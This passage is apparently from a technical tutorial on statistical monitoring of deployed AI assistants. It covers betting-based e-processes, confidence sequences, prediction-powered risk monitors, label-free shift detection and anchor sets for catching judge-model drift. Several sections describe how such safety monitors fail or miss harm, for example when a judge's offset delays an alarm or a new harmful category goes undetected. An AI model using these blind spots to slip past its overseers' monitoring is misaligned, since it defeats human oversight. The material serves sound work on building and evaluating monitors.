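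The share of alarms that are false depends on how many of the monitored systems are acceptable, as it did for the Bayesian tests, so reviewers cannot conclude from a wealth of 100 that only 1% of alarms at that level are false. The rule limits the average loss over all runs with acceptable systems, including the many in which nobody takes any action. Reviewers must fix the permitted expected loss, here 1 unit, before they see the data, although the losses attached to each step can emerge later. They must also use the wealth at the time of the decision, not an earlier peak, because the rule depends on expected wealth.

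### From Ville to current research

Jean Ville introduced this use of betting in 1939. He showed that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy would make a gambler infinitely rich if the event occurred. He called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it limits the chance that a gambler who starts with 1 will win a casino's entire capital. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

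Herbert Robbins and his colleagues turned such processes into statistical methods, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. Robbins and Donald Darling developed *tests of power one*, which limit the false alarm rate but are certain to detect a false hypothesis if they run long enough. A mixture over all rates above 1% gives the monitoring team a test of this kind. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a small specialty until around 2017. Interest then surged, partly because researchers found general ways to test hypotheses that cover many possible distributions at once, for which they had previously had no general theory.

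Shafer's contribution was partly about communication. He argued that p-values are too complicated for a wide audience, whereas everyone understands that a gambler may have been lucky. He suggested that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland replied in *There are natural scores* (2021) that researchers would need real examples in which the goals of the study justify the particular bet and the statistical model is itself uncertain. In monitoring, the goals justify the bet fairly well, because the rate of concern determines it. The statistical model is still uncertain, since a biased judge model can make an acceptable assistant look bad and multiply the team's money many times over.

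*Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, a textbook by Ramdas and Wang (2024, revised 2025), describes the terms "e-value" and "e-process" as only about five years old and notes that many potential users have never met them. It also states that e-processes underlie every anytime-valid method that cannot be improved upon. A team that wants to be able to stop at any time can therefore choose how to bet, but it cannot expect an entirely different method to do better.

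### The cost in power

The main objection to e-processes is that they miss more bad systems than a test designed for a fixed sample. In the running example, if the true rate is 2% and monitoring has to end after 500 conversations, the alarm account reaches 20 in about 40% of runs. A single planned test detects the problem in 54% of runs, and the plan with five scheduled looks detects it in about 58%.

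If monitoring can continue, the e-process needs fewer than 950 conversations on average to detect a rate of 2%, whereas a planned test needs about 1,240 for a 90% chance of detecting it. The e-process eventually detects every system with this rate, though some runs take much longer than average. Ramdas and colleagues report more generally that e-processes have less power at a fixed sample size, but that researchers who stop as soon as they can reject the hypothesis need about as many observations on average as a classical test with the same power, or fewer. Grünwald adds that in many settings researchers have to stop early to achieve this. A team that always grades its full quota would have more power with a planned test.

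Ramdas and colleagues also argue that power is often the wrong standard and that the growth of wealth is a better one. Their argument is more convincing for science, where other researchers can continue the betting, than for a monitoring team with a limited budget. If the team's budget runs out when its wealth has reached only 14, users continue to encounter the violations.

Even with an unlimited budget, an e-process is best at detecting a rate that is too high from the start. A long period of acceptable rates lowers its value, so it takes longer to detect a later deterioration.

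## Confidence sequences: intervals that hold at every look

The alarm account tests a single rate, the tolerated 1%. After an alarm, reviewers will also ask how high the violation rate is, and if there is no alarm, they may want to know which rates are still consistent with the data. A *confidence sequence* gives them a range of plausible rates. The team can update it after every graded conversation, and it remains valid however often they look.

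### One guarantee for all looks

For each n taken separately, an ordinary 95% interval computed after n conversations has at least a 95% probability of containing the true rate. With a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that the intervals contain the true rate for every n simultaneously is at least 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that this puts "for every n" inside the probability statement.

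In the earlier example of a thousand teams, far more than 50 had an ordinary interval that missed the true value at some point. If the teams used confidence sequences, on average no more than 50 would ever have an interval that missed it, however long they monitored.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at any stopping time. The coverage also holds at a look picked in hindsight. If a critic searches a year of logs and quotes the most alarming interval, the chance that it is wrong is still at most 5%. The wealth of an e-process cannot be picked in hindsight this way, because its past peak is not an e-value.

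### From many bets to one interval

The team builds a confidence sequence by opening a betting account against every possible violation rate instead of only 1%. In the account against rate m, each grade multiplies the wealth by 1 + L(x − m), where x is again 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean conversation. The stake L can be positive or negative because the true rate could be above or below m. The team rules out a rate once its account reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

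The interval misses the true rate only if the account against the true rate ever reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that is at most 5%. The other accounts hold bets against false rates, so they are supposed to grow. The team therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of accounts, even though there are infinitely many. To calculate the interval, a computer only has to find the two rates, one on each side of the estimate, at which the wealth is exactly 20.

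Suppose the team uses the adaptive bets described earlier, which follow a running estimate of the violation rate, but now bets against candidate rates both above and below that estimate. With 12 violations in the first 500 conversations, the observed rate is 2.4% and the interval runs from 0.94% to 4.9%.

The tolerated rate of 1% is just inside this interval, but the same count triggers an alarm because it gives the account that bets only on 2% a wealth of 29. The adaptive account against 1% has a wealth of only 12, because its bets depended on estimating the rate as the data came in. A team can make its interval and alarm agree by using the same bets for both.

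### Dividing the error over all sample sizes

The simplest construction needs no betting. *Hoeffding's inequality* says that if n independent grades lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is at least r away from the true rate is at most 2 exp(−2nr²). Setting this to 5% gives an interval for one planned look, with a half-width of

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

After 10,000 conversations, this is 1.4 percentage points.

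To cover every look, the team can give each sample size its own share of the 5% error probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a share of 6/(π²n²) at sample size n. These shares add up to 1 because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The look after the first conversation gets about 3 of the 5 percentage points, and the look after the 10,000th gets a probability of about 3 in ten billion. With so little error allowed, the half-width at 10,000 conversations grows to 3.4 points.

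Much of this width is unnecessary. The looks after 9,999 and 10,000 conversations use almost the same data and will nearly always agree, but the method gives each its own share of the 5%, as if they were unrelated. If the team looks only at the end of each day, it can divide the 5% over days instead, which reduces the half-width on day 100 to 2.6 points. The guarantee then covers only those daily looks.

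### The stitched boundary

Howard and colleagues avoid most of this waste by giving each share of the error probability to a range of sample sizes. Each range runs until the sample size doubles, so one range covers conversations 8,192 to 16,383. Within a range, they use an e-process with a stake suited to samples of that size, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of an error at any look in the range. They then join the limits for all the ranges into one smooth curve, the *stitched boundary*. The range that contains the 10,000th conversation gets an error probability of about 1 in 2,500.

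For grades of 0 or 1, the half-width of the 95% sequence is

0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05)) / n),

or 2.1 points at 10,000 conversations. Howard and colleagues print 1.7 in place of 0.85, because their example is for more variable data. Anyone who copies the 1.7 for a violation rate gets a valid interval that is twice as wide as necessary.

A more serious mistake is to drop the other constants. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) cites Howard and colleagues for a stitched bound with a half-width of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05) / 2n), which is only 1.8 points at 10,000 conversations. For this formula, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of error at 5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and 1.25% after 1, 2, 4 and 8 conversations. These bounds total more than 5% by the second look, and their sum grows without limit as the sample keeps doubling.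 The proof by Howard and colleagues requires the bounds to add up to no more than the permitted error.

If the true rate is 50%, a refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that intervals from the simplified formula will eventually miss it with probability 1. The excess error accumulates very slowly, so it may not matter in Mohandas's experiments, which stop after at most 40 answers per question. The formula is probably also safe for rates near 1%, where Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. But a monitoring team could not honestly tell its reviewers that the formula has a proven guarantee.

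Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched boundary only when a simple formula is essential. In practice they prefer mixtures of several bets. One of these, the *normal mixture*, also has a simple formula, and a team can tune it to be narrowest at a chosen sample size. At 10,000 conversations, its half-width is 1.5 points if it was tuned for that sample size and still only 1.8 points if it was tuned for 100, so the team doesn't need to know in advance how long monitoring will last.

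### Why these intervals fail for rare violations

These intervals are all too wide to be much use for a violation rate near 1%. If the team finds 100 violations in 10,000 conversations after 100 days of grading, the stitched interval runs from 0 to 3.1%, so the team can't rule out a rate of 0.1% or 3%. Even the Hoeffding interval for a single planned look extends to 2.4%.

The reason is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any data between 0 and 1, including the most variable kind. Grades vary most when half the outputs are violations, which gives them a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. At a violation rate of 1%, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 points. An ordinary interval for one planned look uses this smaller standard deviation and has a half-width of only 0.2 points.

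An *empirical-Bernstein* interval estimates the variability from the data. Before each grade, the team predicts it, for example by the average of the grades so far. It then adds up the squared differences between the grades and the predictions. If V is this sum and is at least 1, Howard and colleagues give a 95% confidence sequence with a half-width of

(1.7 × √(V × (ln ln(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2V) + 13) / n.

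With 100 violations in 10,000 conversations, V is about 99 and the half-width is 0.58 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.42% to 1.58%, which rules out the 2% rate of concern. This method requires only that the grades lie between 0 and 1 and that the team makes each prediction before seeing the grade. Bad predictions widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

The formula gives a wide interval early on, because the last two terms in the brackets matter more when there are few violations. With 10 violations in 1,000 conversations, the interval runs from 0 to 3.9%. The adaptive bets on the running estimate give an interval of 0.34% to 2.2% for the same count.

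Betting intervals adjust to the variability because the team chooses its stakes from past results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed them for any scores between 0 and 1, including severity ratings on a scale. For each candidate average, they split the initial wealth between an account that bets the true average is higher and one that bets it is lower. The stakes are smaller if past scores varied more, and they shrink as the sample grows. In simulations, these intervals were about as wide as the alternatives for scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability, but much narrower for scores that varied little and were lopsided. Violation grades are also lopsided and vary little when the violation rate is near 1%.

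The table below compares the methods for the running example. The last column gives the sample size at which the interval would exclude 2% if the observed rate were 1%.

| Method | Valid at | Half-width at 10,000 conversations | Conversations needed to exclude 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | one planned look | 1.4 points | 18,000 |
| Normal mixture, tuned for 10,000 | every look | 1.5 points | 24,000 |
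| Stitched | every look | 2.1 points | 45,000 |
| Divided error | every look | 3.4 points | 139,000 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | every look | 0.58 points | 4,400 |
| Bets on the running estimate | every look | 0.33 points | 1,400 |

At 100 conversations a day, the last method would need two weeks to exclude 2%, and the divided-error method would need almost four years. The choice of method matters much more here than the choice between one planned look and unlimited looks.

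### The asymptotic version

An *asymptotic confidence sequence* also uses the estimated variability, but it treats the average as if it followed a bell curve, which becomes a good approximation in large samples. It requires independent observations with a finite variance, or something close to that, but the values don't need known limits. With 100 violations in 10,000 conversations, a version tuned for that sample size has a half-width of 0.30 points, slightly less than the betting interval's.

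For rare violations, the approximation can fail badly at the start. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 conversations contain no violations. The estimated variability is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0% and excludes the true rate. Waiting for more violations before the first look improves the approximation, but *Confidence Horizons* cautions against confusing an asymptotic sequence with an exact one that starts late. The exact sequence has at least 95% coverage from its stated starting point, whereas the asymptotic sequence's coverage only approaches 95%.

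It is also easy to underestimate how much wider an interval must be to hold at every look. The formula in *Anytime-valid inference for continuous monitoring* (Nguyen, 2026), a practical tutorial for online experiments, produces an interval 55% wider than an ordinary one at the sample size for which it is tuned and 82% wider at a hundred times that size, and the ratio of the widths keeps growing slowly. The tutorial nevertheless puts the extra width at 20–40% at the planned maximum sample size and claims that the ratio approaches 1 as data accumulate. Howard and colleagues also have a construction that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

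### Experience in model evaluations

Asiaee measured the benefit of betting intervals on a different problem, testing explanations of how a neural network works. The tests alter the network's internal activity and check whether the explanation still holds. Certifying an explanation was 10 to 30 times more efficient with betting intervals than with the divided-error method. Like violations, a good explanation's failures on these tests are rare.

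Khosravi and Huo measured how much power a team loses if it uses a method that allows unlimited looks and then looks only once. Their method ranks AI models using betting accounts for each pair of models. At a single planned look halfway through the test items, it certified about as many differences between models as the strongest fixed-sample procedure, and they report little loss of power at later looks too.

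That is a smaller disadvantage than the interval widths might suggest, possibly because many pairs of models differ so clearly, or so little, that a moderately wider interval doesn't change the verdict. An assistant whose violation rate is close to the limit is a harder case. A benchmark also has a fixed number of items, so by the halfway point much less remains unknown than in a deployment whose traffic continues indefinitely.

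Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences to reduce the number of questions a new model must answer. They estimate its accuracy on a fixed set of questions and can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They predict from earlier models' records which questions the new model will get right, and use these predictions to choose what to ask next.

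In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than these more elaborate strategies. Their analysis suggests this is because the predictions can be wrong, and because a strategy that rarely selects some questions has to bet more cautiously to remain valid. Similarly, a monitoring team that concentrates on suspicious conversations may find more violations but learn the overall rate more slowly than it would from a random sample.

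### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the interval at the moment of stopping, but not the observed rate inside it. That rate is still biased by the decision to stop, as it would be with any other method. Suppose the team looks once a day, uses the adaptive bets and stops when its interval excludes 1%. To stop on the first day, it needs at least six violations in 100 conversations. With exactly six, it would report a rate of 6% and an interval from 1.2% to 16%. If the true rate is 2%, the reported rate is three times the true one, but the interval still contains the true rate. Reviewers should therefore look at the whole interval, which in this case shows little more than that the rate is above 1%.

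The 95% also refers to all monitoring runs, including unpublished ones. If the true rate is exactly 1% and teams publish only when their interval excludes 1%, every published interval is wrong, just as with ordinary intervals. A confidence sequence only limits how often this happens, to at most 50 in a thousand teams on average. Readers can rely on the 95% only if teams report their intervals whatever the result.

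### Combining intervals from successive looks

If the true rate is constant, the team can narrow its intervals without weakening the 95% guarantee. With probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so their overlap does too. The team can therefore report the range from the highest lower end so far to the lowest upper end so far. For example, if the interval was 0.5% to 1.6% last week and is 0.4% to 1.5% today, the team can report 0.5% to 1.5%. This does not work with ordinary 95% intervals, because each has its own 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the overlap misses it if any one of them does.

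If the rate drifts, the overlap can be wrong even when every interval is right. Suppose an assistant's violation rate is 0.5% for its first 10,000 graded conversations and 1.5% for the next 10,000. If the counts match these rates, the empirical-Bernstein interval is 0.04% to 0.96% at the halfway point and 0.62% to 1.38% at the end. Each interval contains the average rate up to that look, which is 0.5% at the halfway point and 1% at the end. Their overlap, 0.62% to 0.96%, contains neither the final average nor the current rate of 1.5%. Reviewers who relied on the overlap would wrongly conclude that the assistant currently meets the 1% standard.

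With a larger change, the intervals may not overlap. If the second rate were 3%, the final interval would lie entirely above the first. The team would then at least know that the rate had changed or that this was one of the 5% of sequences that miss the true rate at some look. After a smaller change, the intervals still overlap, so the team gets no such warning, and the narrow overlap looks like an unusually precise estimate.

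A team that cannot rule out drift should report only the latest interval and choose a method that allows for drift. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove their guarantee for a constant average, so it does not apply to a drifting rate. The empirical-Bernstein interval of Howard and colleagues remains valid under drift, but as an interval for the running risk, which is the average of the true rates so far. In the example, even the correct final interval ends at 1.38%, below the 1.5% rate that users now face.

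## Watching a deployed model's error rate when true labels are scarce

A confidence sequence for the *running risk*, the average of an assistant's true violation rates since monitoring began, can also serve as an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced this method, and later risk monitors build on it. It tests whether a model has become worse since release. It requires a correct grade for every output it counts, and such grades are often scarce or late. Later methods need fewer correct grades or none, but those that need none rely on assumptions that a team cannot check without correct grades.

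### An alarm from two bounds

Before release, the team grades a sample of outputs and calculates an upper bound on the violation rate. After release, it keeps calculating an anytime-valid lower bound on the running risk. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the running risk > upper bound before release + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase reviewers will accept. If the running risk never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

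Suppose the team found 25 violations in 5,000 conversations before release. The observed rate is 0.5%, and the upper bound is about 0.74%. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the alarm is raised when the lower bound on the running risk passes 1.24%. If 2% of the live conversations are violations, the lower bound from the empirical-Bernstein formula given earlier reaches that level after about 10,000 conversations. If the original rate were known to be exactly 0.5%, the threshold would be 1%, and the bound would pass it after about 6,300. At 100 conversations a day, uncertainty about the original rate delays the alarm by more than five weeks.

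Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a team can use a fixed limit instead, as the reviewers in the running example do. A fixed limit also removes the need to compare the model's error rate with its rate in the pre-release test. If the test conversations were easier than real traffic, that comparison could set off the alarm even though neither the model nor its users had changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound because the error rate may drift. In one simulation, they made the data harder for a classifier after every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the rise in the classifier's running risk.

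### Harmful and harmless changes

A deployed assistant's traffic changes constantly. Before a holiday, for example, more people may ask for recipes. Some monitoring methods raise an alarm whenever new data differ from old data, so the team would have to investigate every such change. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a change harmful only if it raises the error rate by more than the tolerance.

How a model's inputs look does not reliably show whether a change in them is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then distorted the images and tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. When they added three levels of fog to photographs in another experiment, only the thickest consistently did enough harm to matter.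 In their simulations, changing the proportions of two classes could either raise or lower a classifier's error rate, depending on the original proportions.

### A bad average and a bad day

Testing whether the running risk is acceptable is different from testing whether every day's rate is acceptable. Suppose the assistant's violation rate is 0.5% on weekdays and 2% at weekends, perhaps because different people use it. If monitoring starts on a Monday, the running risk never exceeds 0.93%, which is below the 1% standard. A monitor of the running risk should therefore raise no alarm, even though the assistant exceeds 1% every Saturday and Sunday. If monitoring starts on a Saturday, the running risk is 2% for the first two days, so the same assistant fails the standard.

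A betting account can test the stricter hypothesis with any stakes. For example, the team could bet on 2% at weekends and stake nothing on weekdays. Its wealth would then reach 20 in the fourth or fifth weekend on average.

That account does not suit a promise about the average, because its alarm would be false if reviewers had agreed only to limit the running risk. An account with a constant stake is safe for both hypotheses if the conversations are independent. Its expected wealth is then the product of each conversation's expected factor, and for a given average, a product of positive numbers is largest when the numbers are equal. So if the running risk never exceeds 1%, expected wealth never exceeds 1, and an argument like Ville's again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

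*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, placing the betting monitor of Timans and colleagues (2025) among methods that test for a violation at any single moment, whereas its own monitor tests for lasting deterioration. Which is better depends on what the developer has promised. A low error rate on weekdays doesn't help users who are harmed at weekends, but a team that reacts to every bad day may withdraw an assistant whose overall error rate is acceptable.

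### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

Suppose humans can grade only 100 conversations a day, while a judge model can grade thousands. *Prediction-powered* methods use the machine grades to make the estimate more precise and the human grades to remove the judge's bias. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the running risk.

Each day, the team draws two random samples from the same traffic, for example 100 conversations for humans to grade and 1,500 others. The judge grades both samples. Let h be the share of violations that humans find in the small sample, m the share that the judge flags in that same sample, and M the share it flags in the large one. The estimate for the day is

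h + η(M − m),

where η (eta) is a weight of at least 0.

If humans find two violations among the 100 conversations and the judge flags four of them, h is 2% and m is 4%. If the judge flags 3% of the large sample, the small sample probably contained more suspicious conversations than usual. With a weight of 1, the estimate falls from 2% to 1%, and with a weight of 0.5 it falls to 1.5%.

This estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is badly biased. Both samples come from the same traffic, so on average the judge flags the same share of each and the term in brackets is zero. That leaves the human rate, which is correct on average. Like a betting stake, the weight may depend on earlier results but not on the grades it will multiply. The team then averages the daily estimates, calculates an anytime-valid lower bound and compares it with the limit as before.

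The best weight depends on how closely the judge agrees with the humans. For n human-graded and N other conversations, it is

η = Cov(human grade, machine grade) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(machine grade)).

If the judge's grades are unrelated to the human ones, the covariance is zero and the method uses only the human grades. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from the previous 60 steps.

They tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from several standard benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. A second language model answered the questions too, and its answers served as the machine labels. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, and the running risk passed the limit at about step 280. A monitor that used only the known answers raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered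 monitor did so at about step 500. The timing depended on the labelling model:

| Labelling model | Average alarm step, weight fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest labelling model and a fixed weight, the machine labels brought almost no benefit. With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the alarm came about 80 steps earlier than with true labels alone. This saved 80 of 530 true labels but required about 6,750 machine labels. In runs without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its target. However, the target was a generous 25% in total unless stated otherwise, and a 5% limit would have delayed every alarm.

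The saving may be even smaller for rare violations. Suppose the true rate is 2%, the limit is 1%, and the judge finds 80% of violations but also flags 1% of clean conversations. With 15 machine grades for every human one, the best weight is 0.58, and the variance of the estimate falls by 46%. But the estimate from a single human grade can then range from −0.58 to 1.58 instead of from 0 to 1, and the lower bound has to allow for this. According to Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for the delay, with the bound tuned for each method and a 5% chance of error, the number of human grades needed falls only from about 1,560 to 1,420. The simple alarm account that bets on 2% needs fewer than 950 on average and no machine grades. A team with a fixed limit and a clear rate of concern should compare the two methods before paying for a judge.

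Machine grades also don't help if quality drops in only a small part of the traffic. Li monitored answer quality with a cheap judge that graded every item and an expensive judge that stood in for human reviewers and graded a sample. He then lowered the helpfulness of answers on one topic, creative writing, by choosing answers that the cheap judge overrated. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of this drop, even when the expensive judge graded 30% of the items. A monitor with a separate betting account for each topic and criterion could detect it. In Li's main comparison, this monitor with 30% sampling detected the localised drop in 72% of runs, at 43% of the cost of having the expensive judge grade everything.

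### Monitoring without any labels

Some developers have no true labels after release. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. They use labelled data from before release to choose the threshold on estimated error that best separates large errors from small ones. After release, they count how often the estimated error exceeds it.

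A judge that flags suspected violations can play the same part. The assistant's violation rate equals

share flagged − share flagged wrongly + share of violations missed.

The team can observe what share of conversations the judge flags today, but without labels it cannot tell how many of those flags are wrong. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the share flagged wrongly, averaged over the time since release, never exceeds its level before release. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations in the pre-release test and now flags 2%. If the assumption holds, at least 1.5% of conversations are violations, and an alarm is justified. But if history students have started asking about warfare, the judge may now wrongly flag 1.5% of conversations, and the true violation rate could be as low as 0.5%.

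Schirmer and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025 for models that keep adapting after release. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes that wrong flags may become more common, but only by as much as the share of violations missed. This assumption is weaker, because missed violations raise the true rate and so offset some wrong flags, but it still concerns quantities that nobody can measure without labels.

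Amoukou and colleagues found only small breaches of their assumption in realistic tests, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly. They removed certain groups, such as houses above the median on some feature, from four datasets, trained models on the remaining data, and then gradually brought those groups back. Their error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but before release they could still find thresholds at which at most 20% of the flags were wrong. After release, that share almost always stayed below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%.

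A small error in the judge's flag rate matters more as data accumulate. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is exactly at the limit of 1%, but the judge flags 1.1%. An account that bets on 1.1% will reach a wealth of 20, and raise a false alarm, after about 62,000 grades on average. That takes 20 months at 100 grades a day, but six days at 10,000. More machine grades reduce the random error but leave the judge's offset unchanged, so the false alarm comes sooner. A true rate below the limit would leave room for an offset as large as the gap, but the team cannot measure that gap without labels.

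An offset can also delay or prevent an alarm. In an image-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues, the true running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm before the test ended.

If machine grades are off by a constant amount, a team can cancel the offset by comparing the grades with their earlier level. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies this idea to safety classifiers, the models that block or pass an assistant's outputs. Small probes are trained on the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong. The average of these estimates equals the true error rate only if the probes are accurate for current traffic, and a change in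 traffic can make them inaccurate. The monitor therefore counts the decisions that look doubtful and raises an alarm if they become more frequent than in a period without drift.

Sandoval and Topcu gradually mixed ten kinds of harmful content, which the probes had not seen in training, into ordinary traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when about 11.5% of incoming items came from the new category. It also raised an alarm in 14 of the 90 runs in which the traffic did not change. This was within the 30% that the researchers had allowed, but it would be too many for a team that must do a costly review after every alarm. A simpler monitor, which applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's confidence scores, also detected all 100 changes and raised no false alarms, but it reacted slightly later, typically when the new category reached 13.4% of incoming items.

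A monitor that compares a proxy with its own past can also miss new kinds of harmful content. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu collected labels, repaired the probes and added the new kind of content to the reference traffic. Two of their five such sequences ended with a harmful category that raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so much similar material. Without an alarm, nobody collected labels, so the researchers could not confirm that the new content was harmless. A team that uses a label-free monitor could guard against this by grading a small random sample on a fixed schedule, even when there is no alarm.

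### When the judge changes

A judge model can change without the team's knowledge, for example when its provider releases a new version, and the violation count then shifts even if the assistant stays the same. If humans grade a fresh sample every day, the prediction-powered estimate remains correct, because the same judge grades both of that day's samples and its new bias cancels out. A team that treats the judge's grades as the truth could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant.

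Li's solution is the fixed set of human-graded items mentioned earlier, which he calls an *anchor set*. Humans grade the set, which had 200 items in his main experiments, once before monitoring starts. After every five items of ordinary traffic, the current judge regrades one random anchor. A change in the assistant cannot affect these old items or their human grades, so if the average gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed.

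Li bets against the hypothesis that this gap has stayed at its original level. Each of the five quality criteria has two betting accounts, one for bets that the judge has become harsher and one for bets that it has become more lenient. An alarm is raised only when one of these ten accounts reaches a wealth of 100, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 10%. Li uses a separate set of accounts to monitor the quality of the assistant's answers.

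When a stricter judge makes the answers look worse, both families may raise an alarm, and the quality alarm may come first. Li therefore adds a *guard window*, a waiting period after a quality alarm. If the anchors have also raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is "judge"; otherwise it is "system". An anchor alarm without a quality alarm also gives "judge", and no alarm at all gives "none". With a window of 300 items, the team in the running example would wait three days before blaming the assistant.

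To test this, Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. On ratings of assistant answers, the anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of about 500 items. Another table in the paper gives 97%, perhaps because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On ratings of summaries, the anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and a regrade after every 20 items, they detected it in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

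Li never attributed this change to the assistant, partly because his quality monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them. For a safety metric, a lenient judge is arguably more dangerous than a strict one, because the violation count falls and reassures everyone.

A harder test used the same judge with stricter instructions, which lowered most scores and so could trigger false quality alarms. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, Li also made the assistant worse. The table shows how many runs ended with the verdict "judge", which he counts as correct in both halves:

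| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter instructions lowered scores more for summaries, so the anchors reacted faster on summaries. (Li's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but his table covers 120 runs.) A longer window improved the verdicts without reducing the number of real quality drops detected, but it delayed the decision to blame the assistant.

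These successes include many runs in which the assistant had also become worse. Of the 110 runs with the verdict "judge" on assistant answers, 53 also contained a drop in quality, which the verdict does not show. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. After this verdict, the team should therefore recheck the assistant with a trusted judge or with humans rather than dismiss the alarm.

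The mathematical guarantee is only that, if the assistant changes and the judge does not, the chance of attributing the change to the judge is at most 10%. Li claims in his conclusion that there is a similar limit on attributing a change in the judge to the assistant, but his proof does not establish one. That risk depends on whether the anchors raise an alarm soon enough. In a simulation with a much harsher judge, the monitor made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs when it used a window of 50 items and only 50 anchors, regraded after every 20 items. With 200 anchors regraded after every five items, it never did so on the same data.

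A team that monitors rare violations would need to include many known violations among its anchors. A random set of 200 conversations at a 1% violation rate contains only about two, too few to reliably show that the judge had begun to miss them. However, the judge's error rate on a set with added violations would differ from its error rate on live traffic. Li also warns that his anchors pool all topics, so they are less likely to reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming. If the safety standard changes, humans have to grade the anchors again.

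### Labels that arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that their method also works when true labels arrive late or in batches. If grading takes ten days for every conversation, the guarantee still holds and the alarm comes ten days later. The guarantee can fail, however, if the length of the delay depends on the grade.

Suppose a conversation counts as a violation once the developer upholds a user's complaint, which usually takes two days, and as clean after 30 days without a complaint. On day 10 of monitoring, only violations have final grades, so the observed violation rate is 100% however safe the assistant is. Human graders introduce a similar bias if they review the most suspicious conversations first.

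The team can avoid the bias by counting a day's conversations only after all of them have final grades. With a 30-day complaint period, however, no alarm could come in the first month.

A faster method works if the alarm account uses a fixed stake. The team counts every undecided conversation as clean for the time being and recalculates the account's wealth when a complaint succeeds. This can only undercount violations, so the wealth never exceeds what it would be with complete grades. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5%, and the team can react to a wave of complaints within days.

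The same shortcut would not be valid for showing that the rate is acceptably low. To be cautious, the safety account would have to count undecided conversations as violations. At 100 conversations a day, nearly 3,000 would be undecided at any time, which would reduce the account's wealth to almost nothing. A developer who wants to show that the assistant is safe therefore has to wait for the complaint period to end, although a reviewer who suspects that it is unsafe may not have to.

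Machine grades are available immediately, but they cannot fully make up for the delay in human grades. If human grades take ten days, the team can correct today's machine grades only with the judge's errors from ten days ago. The corrected estimate is right only if the judge makes the same errors on today's traffic, and label-free methods need the same kind of assumption. The team could use this estimate as an early warning and reserve the formal alarm for days with complete human and machine grades.

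## Late changes, dependent data and updated models

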